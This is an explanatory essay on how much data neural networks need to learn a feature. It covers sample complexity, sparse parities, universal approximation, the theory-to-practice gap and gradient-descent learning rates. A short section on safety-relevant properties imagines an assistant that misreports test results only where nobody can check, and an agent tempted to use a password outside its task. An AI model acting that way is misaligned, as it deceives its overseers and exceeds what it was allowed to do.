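# How much data a neural network needs to learn a particular feature

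## What it means to learn a feature, and how the data are counted

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. A network trained on a single dataset can learn some regularities quickly and fail to learn others that are just as real and useful. Researchers have offered three explanations, which can all be true at once. The regularity may have a mathematical form that makes it hard to find. It may appear too rarely, or reduce the training error too little, to have much effect on the weights. Or the network may learn a simpler regularity instead, because it works almost as well. Developers of AI systems try to make their models honest and restrained through training data, and would like to know how much data that takes.

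### The parts of training

A *feature* is a function of the input that is useful for predicting the target. For a spam filter, "the message asks for a password" is a feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines this precisely for tasks with two labels, +1 and −1. A feature f assigns a real number to every input x, and it is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero, where y is the correct label.

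By that definition, people need not be able to notice a feature. Ilyas and colleagues changed each photograph in a set very slightly, so that a standard classifier put it in a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, yet a network trained on these photographs did well on ordinary ones, so the tiny changes must have carried patterns that correlate with the classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts the same definition and stresses that features in this sense belong to the data, regardless of how a particular network uses them.

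A *training example* is one input together with its target, such as an e-mail and the label "spam", or a stretch of text and the word that comes next. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the network's output on an example is from the target. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of predicting a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements, with the squared difference between predicted and actual weight as the loss. An error of 200 grams then gives a loss of 40,000, four times the loss for an error of 100 grams.

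*Gradient descent* lowers the loss by small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how the average loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number. If a spam filter gives the word "lottery" too little weight, the step raises that weight a touch. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples instead of the whole dataset.

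Language models usually go through more than one phase of training. *Pretraining* is the long first phase on broad data, for example predicting the next word across a vast collection of web pages. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter, later phase that shapes behaviour, for example by training on several thousand conversations in which the assistant admits that it does not know an answer. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use, as when a spam filter trained on English mail is used to sort German mail.

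### How many examples are enough

A learner's sample complexity, m(ε, δ), is the smallest number of independent random examples from which it produces, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose error rate is at most ε. For example, if ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a spam filter may missort at most one message in a hundred, and the chance of training a filter that does worse may be at most 5%. If many teams each trained a filter on their own random sample of m(0.01, 0.05) messages, we would expect at least 95% of the filters to meet the 1% error limit.

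Both allowances, δ and ε, are necessary. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine someone on an unfamiliar island learning to pick tasty papayas by colour and softness. Even if 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, there is a small chance that every papaya in the sample tastes bad, and no learning method can make up for that. The allowance δ covers this chance. The error allowance ε covers the finer details of the papaya population that a finite sample misses even when it is representative.

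The number of examples needed depends on the learner as well as the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider how many the best algorithm for a class of functions needs, whereas the lecture notes *The PAC Model* define sample complexity for one particular algorithm. The difference is large for neural networks, since gradient descent can need many examples to learn a feature that the best possible algorithm could learn from a few.

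The definition is also less strict than it looks. Skalse (2023) points out in *VC Theory Overview* that it measures error on the same distribution that supplied the training data, so the guarantee no longer applies under distribution shift. Skalse also notes that a learner could count as successful even if it never proposes the correct function, provided its error is low.

Sample complexity is measured in unique examples. Training normally runs through the same data many times, so passes over the data and steps of gradient descent are counted separately. The three counts are related by passes = steps × batch size ÷ unique examples.

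Results can look contradictory when the number of unique examples is confused with the amount of training. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on strings of 18 bits, where the label depended on whether an odd number of nine particular bits were 1. With 80,000 unique examples and 10,000 steps of 256 examples each, or 32 passes through the data, accuracy on new inputs was 50.1%, about chance. With the same number of unique examples and 100,000 steps, or 320 passes, it was 100%. A dataset of only 8,000 examples gave 75.7% after 10,000 steps. Paren attributes the gap to the speed of optimization, because the network that scored 50.1% had not fitted its training data either. Whether 80,000 examples were enough therefore depended on the number of steps, and any claim about how much data a feature needs has to include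 that number. The percentages themselves come from small models on an artificial task, so they are a poor guide to other networks and tasks.

### A bulb and a thousand switches

The data needed to learn a feature can be counted exactly for one artificial feature. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) pictures it as a light bulb and a row of switches. Suppose there are 1,000 switches but only three affect the bulb, and flipping any one of them always turns the bulb on or off. The learner gets random settings of all the switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to predict the bulb's state for new settings.

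This is a *sparse parity*. The function takes d input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of the k chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Here k = 3 and d = 1,000. If the three chosen bits are 1, 0 and 1, an even number of them are 1, so the output is 0 and the bulb is off.

A network can easily represent the function. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, note that a single hidden layer with k units is enough, so three units are enough here. If s is the sum of the three relevant bits, the units can take s, s − 1 and s − 2 as inputs, each outputting its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Adding their outputs with weights 1, −2 and 2 gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, as required.

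Do the data determine which three switches matter? The number of candidates is

1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6 = 166,167,000,

so naming the right one takes about 27.3 bits of information. Barak and colleagues state the key fact about parities: over random inputs, any wrong candidate is completely uncorrelated with the right one, which means that the two agree on exactly half of all inputs. Each random example therefore rules out about half of the wrong candidates still standing. After 10 examples some 162,000 of them survive on average, and after 20 about 158. After 40 the expected number is 166,166,999 ÷ 2⁴⁰, or about 0.00015. The chance that even one wrong candidate survives cannot exceed that figure. A few dozen examples determine the answer.

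This is far fewer than the general bound gives. For any finite list H of candidate rules that contains the true one, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough, where |H| is the length of the list. A rule with error above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, and summing this over the list bounds the chance that any such rule fits them all. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives 2,354 examples for the bulb. Parities need fewer because a wrong parity is wrong on half of all inputs, so random examples rule it out much sooner than a rule that fails on one input in a hundred. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so for parities, doubling the number of switches to 2,000 adds only about three examples.

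The count of 40 examples assumes a learner that can check every candidate for the three switches, which gradient descent does not do. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) collects guarantees for gradient training that require a number of examples that grows as a power of d, while the number needed to determine the switches grows only as the logarithm of d.

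The count also depends on knowing in advance that the answer is a parity of three bits. Without that knowledge, 40 examples do little to identify the function, because a large network can represent many functions that match all 40 labels but differ from the parity on other inputs. Paren's transformers had a similar problem. Trained on 2,400 examples of the 18-bit task, they averaged 99.3% accuracy on those examples and 53.7% on new ones. The examples were more than enough to identify the right nine bits, since there are only 48,620 ways to choose nine bits out of 18, but the networks fitted them in some other way.

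Learning theory has a standard decomposition that corresponds to the three questions. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, split the error of a trained network, over and above the unavoidable part, as follows:

excess error ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimization error (on average over training samples).

Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best function the network can represent. Statistical error is the largest gap, over all functions the network can represent, between the loss on the sample and the loss on the whole distribution. Optimization error is the amount by which the trained network's loss on the sample exceeds the lowest loss the network could reach on it. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet (2007) argued that imperfect optimization changes the usual trade-off between the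 other two errors when learning problems are large. As Jiao and colleagues point out, many later analyses nonetheless set optimization error to zero. These analyses assume a procedure that finds the best fit to the sample, so their theorems don't show whether gradient descent would find it.

The correspondence is inexact in one case. Paren's networks with 2,400 examples had almost no error on their training data, and so almost no optimization error, but gradient descent had still not found the parity. When a network is large enough to memorise its sample, a low training loss is weak evidence that it has learned any particular feature.

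Gradient descent also has no fixed data requirement for a given feature. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sparse parities 50 times at each combination of dataset size and width (the number of hidden units), and found that wider networks could succeed with fewer examples. In their analysis, more training steps or lucky starting weights can also compensate for having less data.

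### Having a feature and acting on it

A network can contain a feature without using it. Suppose one hidden unit computes the parity of the three switches exactly, but the weight from that unit to the output is zero. Anyone who inspected the unit would find the parity, but deleting the unit would not change the network's predictions.

Information can also be present but hard to extract. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) give the example of an encrypted photograph, which contains all the information in the original but is nearly useless for training without the key. They use "feature" to mean a direction in the activity of a network's units. When the question is how much data a feature needs, that direction is better called a *representation* of the feature. They measure how accessible a representation is by fitting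 a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity in one layer, and checking how well it recovers the feature's value.

A probe of this sort shows that the network represents a feature. Testing whether the output depends on the feature requires changing the feature, or removing its representation, and seeing whether the output changes. In one image classifier, Fel and colleagues extracted 10,000 representations, from simple ones such as patches of colour to complex ones such as ears, and found that the complex ones tended to matter less to the network's decisions. This is a tendency in a single model, but it shows that "the network has learned the feature" can mean either that the network represents the feature or that its behaviour depends on it, which is the meaning that matters for safety.

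### Properties that developers want in all conditions

A *safety-relevant property* is a disposition, such as honesty, that developers want a model to have in all conditions. For example, an honest coding assistant that runs a set of tests and sees two fail will report both failures, even when the user is in a hurry, wants to hear that everything passed, and cannot check.

Another property is staying within the authorised task. Suppose an agent (a model that acts through software tools) is assigned to repair one database and finds a password for a neighbouring system that would let it finish sooner. An agent with this property does not use the password, whether or not anyone is monitoring the session.

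In both cases the behaviour could depend on a feature, which is whether the report matches the test results in the first case and whether an action falls inside the task in the second. Representing the feature would not be enough to produce the behaviour, because a model might well represent that a password lies outside its task and use the password anyway.

The standard definition of sample complexity fits the words "in all conditions" badly. Suppose that nobody can check the model's report in 0.5% of the situations in the training distribution. A model that misreports its results in all of those situations and is truthful everywhere else has an error of 0.5%, which meets the standard ε = 0.01. It may have learned a shortcut, giving reports that pass a check, which predicts the right answer wherever someone can check. If situations that nobody can check become common once the model is in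 use, its error will rise even though the model has not changed.

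## Why being able to represent a function does not make it learnable from data

Three hidden units can represent the rule for the light bulb exactly, and mathematicians proved in 1989 that larger networks can approximate almost any rule closely. The proofs establish only that suitable weights exist, though people often take them as a reason to expect that a network could learn anything. Finding those weights takes examples, and some classes of functions require more examples than any dataset could hold.

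### The universal approximation theorems

A network with one hidden layer of n units computes

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ).

Here x is a list of d input numbers. Hidden unit i multiplies the inputs by its own weights wᵢ, adds up the results, adds a constant bᵢ and applies a fixed function σ. Cybenko (1989) allowed σ to be any continuous function that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. He proved that for every continuous function f on the cube [0,1]ᵈ and every ε > 0, there are a number n and a set of weights for which

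|g(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved this for every closed and bounded region and every σ that never decreases and has the same two limits, even if σ jumps. Both theorems concern the *uniform error*, which is the largest gap between g and f anywhere in the region. This is a stricter standard than the average gap over inputs.

With a single input, a hidden unit with a very large weight has an output that looks like a step from 0 to 1. Adding such steps together gives a staircase that can approximate any function on [0,1] whose slope never exceeds 1. If the interval is divided into 50 equal pieces and the staircase matches the function at the middle of each, it is off by at most about 0.01, because no point is more than 0.01 from the middle of its piece. Each jump takes one hidden unit, so the staircase needs about 50 units.

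Functions of several inputs require another idea, because the output of one hidden unit varies along only one direction. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* recounts that Hornik and his co-authors used the Stone-Weierstrass theorem. Under this theorem, a family of continuous functions can approximate every continuous function if it contains the constants, contains all sums and products of its members, and, for any two points, has a member that takes different values at them. Sums of waves such as cos(w·x + b) meet these conditions, because the product of two cosines is half the sum of two other cosines. Each wave varies along a single direction, so a staircase of hidden units can approximate it, and adding waves only makes the network wider.

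The theorems don't give the size of the network needed. The staircase construction implies a very large one, since cutting each of ten inputs into 50 pieces produces 50¹⁰ boxes, or about 10¹⁷. The theorems also don't give the number of examples needed, because the proofs start with the exact value of f at every point. And the mathematician can choose the weights freely. Kratsios, Cheng and Roy (2025) object in *Beyond Universal Approximation Theorems* that this freedom has little to do with training, where an algorithm has to get the weights from a finite, noisy sample.

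Training can fail to find a network that represents a function even when a fairly small one exists. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* cites work by Telgarsky and by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz on fractal-like functions, which deep networks can express far more compactly than shallow ones but do not learn in practice.

Other kinds of model are universal too. Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. A lookup table with 2¹⁸ = 262,144 entries, one for each input, can represent any rule on 18 bits. But each new example fills in only one entry, so the table does not generalise to inputs it hasn't seen.

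### Barron's rate, VC dimension and no free lunch

Barron (1993) supplied the missing figure for network size. He measured how much a function oscillates by a number C: break the function into waves, multiply the size of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results. For inputs within distance r of the origin, some network with n hidden units then satisfies

mean squared error ≤ (2rC)² / n.

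With r = 1 and C = 1, 400 units bring the mean squared error down to 0.01, whether the function has two inputs or two hundred. However, C may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If C is 1,000, the same accuracy takes 400 million units. Barron's bound also establishes only that such a network exists, not how to find it from data.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, connects what a class of functions can represent to the number of examples needed to learn it. For a class of yes-or-no functions, it is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points (not all in a row) into any two groups, but they cannot do this for any set of four, so their VC dimension is three. The number of examples needed to guarantee low error for every target in the class grows at least in proportion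 to the VC dimension, and no finite number is enough if the dimension is infinite.

So more expressive networks can need more data. Networks of unlimited size can fit any labels on any finite set of points, which makes their VC dimension infinite. Limiting the number of weights does not always make it finite. Kratsios and colleagues point to constructions that approximate functions very quickly as the network grows but have infinite VC dimension, so no sample size guarantees accuracy on new data.

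Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, a related result about learners that see fewer than half of the possible inputs. Whatever method such a learner uses, there is some distribution of inputs and some correct labelling on which its error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For rules on 18 bits, this applies to every learner with fewer than 131,072 examples.

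Yet Paren's transformers learned the 18-bit parity from 80,000 examples. The theorem allows this because it excludes only a learner that does well on every labelling, and the labelling on which a given learner fails need not be a parity or anything else people care about. Any success with fewer examples depends on the learner's assumptions matching the target, and a network's assumptions come from its architecture and how gradient descent trains it.

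### The theory-to-practice gap

No-free-lunch arguments cover all labellings, including ones that no reasonably small network could represent. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved that the difficulty of learning from data remains even for functions that networks approximate very efficiently.

They start with a class of functions on the cube [0,1]ᵈ. A function belongs to the class with rate α if, for every n, some network with at most n nonzero weights comes within n^(−α) of it at every point. The hidden units are the same kind as in the bulb example, and the number of layers and the size of the weights may be limited. A high α means that small networks can approximate the function very closely. With α = 2, for instance, cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes only about 3.2 times as many weights.

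Next they measure how quickly the error can shrink as the number of examples, m, grows. A method may choose any m points in the cube, including at random, and is given the function's exact value at each. It may then use any procedure, with unlimited computing time, to estimate the function from those values. Let β be the largest exponent for which some method guarantees a uniform error of at most a constant times m^(−β) for every function in the class. Stochastic gradient descent is one such method, so it can't guarantee a better exponent than β.

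Perhaps about n examples are enough to determine a network's n weights, in which case β would equal α. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) calls this the naive count and notes that it is correct for several older methods. For example, a polynomial of degree n in d variables has roughly nᵈ coefficients, and about that many samples are enough to achieve the accuracy such polynomials can offer.

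For neural networks the naive count fails badly. If the networks may have at least three layers, Grohs and Voigtlaender find that

β = (1/d) × α / (α + γ).

γ measures how steep a function the networks can produce. It equals θL + ⌊L/2⌋, where L is the largest number of layers allowed, ⌊L/2⌋ is half of L rounded down, and the largest weight may grow roughly like n^θ. With three layers and bounded weights, γ = 1. Since γ is always at least 1, β is at most the smaller of 1/d and α/d.

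When d = 10 and γ = 1, setting α to 1 gives β = 0.05, setting it to 4 gives β = 0.08, and no value of α raises β above 0.1. Extra layers lower β because they add steeper functions to the class. With no limit on the number of layers, β is zero, so no method can guarantee an error that shrinks as a power of the number of examples.

To put this in examples, suppose the rate is 1/d, the most favourable case. A uniform error of 0.1 with ten inputs requires

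m^(−1/10) = 0.1, so m = 10¹⁰.

With 10 inputs, reaching an error of 0.1 takes ten billion examples, up to a constant factor. Halving the error to 0.05 multiplies that number by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and with 20 inputs an error of 0.1 would take 10²⁰ examples. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even for functions that small networks approximate very well.

### A bump between the samples

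The proof places a small bump where the learner has no sample. *Data-Complexity of Operator Learning* (Lanthaler, 2024) gives the simplest form of the argument, for functions with one input and a slope of at most 1. The interval [0,1] is filled with 100 small tents, each 0.01 wide and 0.005 high, and each can point up or down. If the learner has 99 samples, they can reveal the direction of at most 99 tents. If the learner draws a flat line across the remaining tent, it is off by 0.005 at the tip, and if it guesses a direction, it may be off by 0.01. With twice as many samples, the argument needs about twice as many tents, each about half as wide and half as high, so the error falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of samples.

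Grohs and Voigtlaender extend this to d inputs by cutting the cube into at least 2ᵈ × m small cubes, where m is the number of samples. With ten inputs and 10¹⁰ samples, there are 20¹⁰ small cubes, about 10¹³, and at least 99.9% of them contain no sample. Two functions can be zero everywhere except in one of these empty cubes, where one has a bump of height h and the other a dip of depth h. Both are zero at every sample, so the learner must give the same answer for both. At the centre of the cube, that answer is wrong by at least h for one of them. Choosing sample points at random does not help, because most of the cubes stay empty and the bump could be in any of them.

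How high can the bump be if the function is to stay in the class? Write 1/M for its width, up to a constant. A bump of height h then has a slope of about hM, and a network with n weights can produce slopes of at most about n^γ. So the network can draw the bump only if hM is at most n^γ. Smaller networks may miss the bump altogether and output zero, which the definition of the class permits only if h is at most n^(−α). The highest bump that meets both conditions has

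n = M^(1/(α+γ)) and h = M^(−α/(α+γ)).

The small cubes have sides of about m^(−1/d), so M is about m^(1/d). Substituting this gives an error of m^(−(1/d) × α/(α+γ)), which is the rate in the theorem.

The obstacle is therefore a lack of information, which more computing power would not fix. With the parity of three switches, by contrast, a few dozen examples determine the answer, but gradient descent needs many more to find it.

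### Average error and neural operators

A missed bump matters much less if one measures the average error. In the ten-input example, one small cube takes up about one part in 10¹³ of the volume, so a bump of height h confined to it contributes less than a millionth of h to the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error).

The gap is therefore smaller. For root-mean-square error, Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that some method reaches a rate of at least 1/(2 + 2/α), which approaches 1/2 as α grows and does not depend on the number of inputs, d. At a rate of 1/2, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 100 examples instead of ten billion, again up to constants, which may depend on d. They add that this does not imply that an efficient method exists. They also show that no method can beat a rate of 3/2, however large α is.

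Grohs and colleagues tightened that limit to roughly 1/2 + 1/d. With ten inputs, cutting the average error to a tenth then takes at least 46 times as many examples. If α is 10, it takes only about 1.3 times as many weights, so high accuracy still requires a much larger increase in examples than in weights.

They also extended the result to *neural operators*, networks whose input and output are whole functions, such as a weather model that turns a map of today's temperatures into a map of tomorrow's. Even if small neural operators approximate such a mapping very well, the best guaranteed rate is at most 1/2 for root-mean-square error and zero for uniform error over a suitable bounded set of input functions. These limits hold even when the data contain no measurement errors.

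### The worst-case objection

These theorems concern the worst function in a very large class, so they may not describe the functions people want to learn. Grohs and Voigtlaender say their limits apply when all one knows about the target is that networks approximate it well. For operators, Lanthaler notes that if the only assumption is a limit on how fast the output changes with the input, the number of examples must grow exponentially as the allowed error shrinks, even for average error. Yet researchers learn useful operators from moderate amounts of data. He attributes this to the class being too broad to describe the operators people care about, though he finds it difficult to say what the right class would be.

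Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 inputs. At a rate of 1/784, a uniform error of 0.1 would require 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, but networks trained on 60,000 classify new digits from the collection very accurately. Real images have structure that the worst-case functions lack.

Such bounds are also limited because they set no minimum number of examples for learning any single function. A program that outputs that function regardless of the data would "learn" it from zero examples. To explain why one feature takes more examples to learn than another in the same dataset, one has to consider a specific learner and the form of each feature.

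Experiments also suggest that the gap exists in practice. Grohs and Voigtlaender took the name from an experimental study by Adcock and Dexter, which found that common training algorithms generally did not reach the accuracy that approximation theory had shown to be possible. However, the shortfall could come from imperfect optimization as well as from too few examples.

The objection also holds that uniform error is too strict, since most applications only need a low average error. This is fair for digit recognition, but less convincing for a property that developers want in all conditions, as with the assistant that misreports only the results nobody can check. The altered photographs of Ilyas and colleagues are a real example, since the classifier that mislabelled them was accurate on ordinary ones. The theorems don't predict such failures in any particular model, because their bump is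 placed wherever it defeats the learner. They do mean that good average performance cannot guarantee the right behaviour on every input, even when we know a small network could represent that behaviour.

### A positive result and what it assumes

It is sometimes possible to guarantee low uniform error from a noisy sample. Kratsios and colleagues have built an algorithm that does so for a particular kind of transformer.

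It cuts the input cube into qᵈ small cubes and averages the noisy labels in each, which removes most of the noise. It then groups cubes whose averages nearly agree and gives each group one representative point. The network's first layer sends any new input to the representative of its group. Middle layers with random, fixed weights spread the representatives apart, and ordinary linear regression sets the weights of the last layer so that the network outputs the right value for each representative.

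The guarantee assumes that the target is continuous, with a known limit on how quickly it can change. In the main version this limit is a maximum slope, so a bump between the samples can't be very high. The target must also take a limited number of clearly separated values at the centres of the cubes, as a greyscale picture with only four shades would. The noise must average out to zero and rarely be large, no single input may have a positive probability, and the middle layers must be very wide.

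The assumption that requires the most data is that every small cube in which inputs can fall contains enough samples. If the slope is at most 1 and the target error is 0.1, q must be at least 10. With ten input variables spread evenly over the cube, inputs can then fall in any of 10¹⁰ small cubes. Kratsios and colleagues estimate that the number of samples must exceed the number of cubes by a logarithmic factor. The natural logarithm of 10¹⁰ is about 23, so this requires roughly 2.3 × 10¹¹ samples, before allowing for constants and noise.

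So the positive result does not contradict the theory-to-practice gap. Even with a limit on the slope, the number of samples needed is exponential, and the algorithm collects them across the whole input space. The number of cubes falls sharply if the inputs occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space, but that is an assumption about the data, and it does not follow from the ability of networks to represent the target.

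The algorithm also avoids gradient descent. It fits only the first and last layers to the data, using clustering and regression. Kratsios and colleagues consider whether stochastic gradient descent can achieve comparable guarantees to be the central open question. They compare their algorithm with gradient training only in plots for functions of one variable, where a modest number of samples can cover the whole interval.

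## First account: the form of the feature sets its cost

Researchers have worked out how much data gradient descent needs to learn functions that depend on a few inputs hidden among many. The amount depends heavily on the form of the function. A feature takes little data to learn if something simpler correlates with it, because the first steps of training then move the weights in a useful direction. Without such a correlation, learning the feature takes a lot of data. The standard example is the bulb with a thousand switches, where knowing one or two of the three relevant switches doesn't help predict the bulb's state.

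### What averages reveal about a parity

From here on, we write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1, so the parity of three bits is their product, x₁x₂x₃.

Gradient descent learns from averages over examples, which lose most of the detail of single examples. Learning theory represents this with the *statistical query* model, which Barak and colleagues credit to Kearns (1998). Instead of receiving individual examples, the learner chooses a quantity, such as the label times switch 7, and receives its average over the whole distribution, accurate only to within some tolerance.

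Suppose the learner queries the average of y·g(x), where y is the label and g is any function with values between −1 and 1. The answer is the correlation between g and the true parity. Since parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with g sum to at most 1. So at most 100 of the 166,167,000 candidates can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with g, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the tolerance is 0.1, an answer of zero is acceptable for all the others, so it rules out at most 100 candidates. Finding the three switches this way can take more than 1.6 million queries. In general, the number of queries grows as dᵏ.

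Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, made the connection to gradients explicit. They picked the target at random from a large set of parities and calculated how much the gradient varies with the choice. With squared error, the target affects the gradient only through the average of y times the derivative of the network's output, the kind of correlation just described. On 30 bits there are 2³⁰ parities, about a billion, so a typical correlation is at most about 1/33,000 of the derivative's size. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever parity is the target. The argument holds for any network, so a bigger one doesn't help. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports that in the 2017 experiments, a multilayer network did no better than guessing once the strings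 reached 30 bits.

This is strong evidence, but Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that it does not prove that SGD cannot learn parities. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The task is easy for a method that uses examples one at a time. Each example gives an equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, about which switches matter, and slightly more than 1,000 equations are enough to solve for 1,000 unknowns. That method fails when some of the labels are wrong. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe the computing time in that case must grow as a power of d, with an exponent that rises with k, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this belief.

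*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the gradient argument to finite samples. If the learner receives gradients of limited precision for a limited number of training steps, then with high probability its final weights don't depend on the target parity. The paper also shows that transformers learn parity efficiently when they work through intermediate steps. This fits the account because the intermediate steps are simpler features.

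### Progress that the loss does not show

When k and d are small, dᵏ is small enough for networks to learn parities in practice. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with many batch sizes, initial weight distributions and loss functions. With a suitable learning rate, every combination reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. In most designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

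Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that SGD finds the answer by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of their million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they used different examples. Widening the network should speed up a random search in proportion, but it stopped helping beyond a certain width.

Their explanation is that the first gradient already contains weak information about which inputs matter. In an example with 1,001 switches, only the first two determine the target, y = x₁x₂. The network is a single hidden unit that adds up all the switches and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the loss is −y times the output, a gradient step changes the weight on switch i in proportion to the average of y·xᵢ, counting only inputs whose sum is positive.

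- For the first switch, y·x₁ = x₂, because x₁² = 1. When the sum of all the switches is positive, x₂ is slightly more likely to be +1 than −1, and the average comes to about 0.0126.
- For the third switch, which is irrelevant, y·x₃ = x₁x₂x₃, and the average is about a thousand times smaller.

The two relevant weights therefore grow faster than the other 999, even though the network's accuracy is still at chance. An average over m examples is off by about 1/√m, so the difference becomes clear with tens of thousands of examples. With k relevant switches, the trace shrinks to about d^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about d^(k−1) examples.

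Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. During the plateau, this measure rose gradually while loss and accuracy hardly moved, and it distinguished these runs from training on noise. They also proved that, for a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the training time when k is at least 3. So a flat loss curve is weak evidence that a network is failing to learn a feature.

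Their theorem for ordinary two-layer networks is narrower than the experiments. It requires an even k, special starting weights and batches of about dᵏ examples, whereas batches of a single example worked in practice. The experiments covered only small problems, and the number of steps grew faster than the original power law at larger d.

### The information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved how many examples SGD needs when the target has a single hidden direction. In a typical case, each input x consists of d independent numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell curve), and the label depends only on z = θ·x, the component of x along an unknown direction θ. The learner adjusts a guess w, and the overlap m = w·θ measures its progress, with m = 1 for a perfect guess. In 1,000 dimensions,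 a random guess has an overlap of only about 0.03, or 1/√1,000.

Near m = 0, the average loss behaves like a constant minus c·mᵏ. The power k is the *information exponent*. If k = 1, the loss has a nonzero slope at the start. If k = 3, the slope is proportional to m², which is about 0.001 for a random guess, so the slope gives almost no indication of which way to move.

For squared error, k is also the lowest degree of a polynomial in z that correlates with the label. The label z³ has k = 1, because the average of z × z³ is 3. Subtracting 3z gives z³ − 3z, which is uncorrelated with z (3 − 3 = 0) and with quadratics, so its k is 3.

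The theorems concern *online SGD*, which uses each example once, so the number of examples equals the number of steps. Ignoring logarithms, online SGD needs

- about d examples if k is 1 or 2, and
- about d^(k−1) examples if k is 3 or more.

Ben Arous and colleagues also prove that, over a range of step sizes, substantially smaller samples are not enough. So with d = 1,000, learning z³ takes about a thousand examples and learning z³ − 3z takes about a million. The results assume that the average loss falls steadily as the overlap grows and that the first guess is on the correct side of zero, which happens half the time.

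Most of those examples go into the initial search. Once the overlap is clearly above zero, about d more examples are enough to refine the guess. For z³ − 3z, that is about a thousand of the million examples.

### Leaps and staircases

A target with several relevant inputs can be easier than its most complicated part, because finding one input may help to find the next. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the *leap*. Write the target as a sum of products of inputs, and put the products in the order that is best for the learner. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product introduces. For instance,

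x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇

has leap 4. The first product introduces one input, the second introduces two, and the third introduces four. For Gaussian inputs the definition counts a repeated input more than once, so z³ − 3z has leap 3, the same as its information exponent.

The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is called a staircase and has leap 1. Each switch that the network finds lets it detect the next one. The label correlates with x₁ directly. Among inputs with x₁ = 1, the label is 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which correlates with x₂. Among inputs with x₁ = x₂ = 1, it is 2 + x₃, which correlates with x₃.

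The product x₁x₂x₃ on its own has leap 3 because no part of it can be learned before the rest. Even a learner that already knew about x₁ would be left with x₂x₃, which is uncorrelated with x₂ alone and with x₃ alone.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about d^(leap−1) examples, or d if that is larger. With d = 1,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives

- staircase: 1,000 examples;
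- x₁x₂x₃ alone: 1,000² = 1,000,000 examples.

A few dozen examples are enough to determine either function. By this estimate, gradient descent needs about 25 times that many for the staircase and about 25,000 times for the parity. Adding the term x₁ to the parity, to make x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, lowers the leap to 2 and the predicted number of examples to about a thousand.

The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose random starting weights favour no direction, and target functions that depend on a fixed number of inputs. It excludes rare combinations of coefficients because earlier work had found some leap-1 functions that networks do not learn at the expected rate.

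Abbe and colleagues prove a more limited result. Their theorems cover two-layer networks learning a certain class of polynomials from Gaussian inputs, with training that adjusts one layer at a time and keeps the first-layer weights within set limits. For the Gaussian version of the product, z₁z₂z₃, the theorem gives about d² steps. For switches that take only the values +1 and −1, the figure of a million is still a conjecture.

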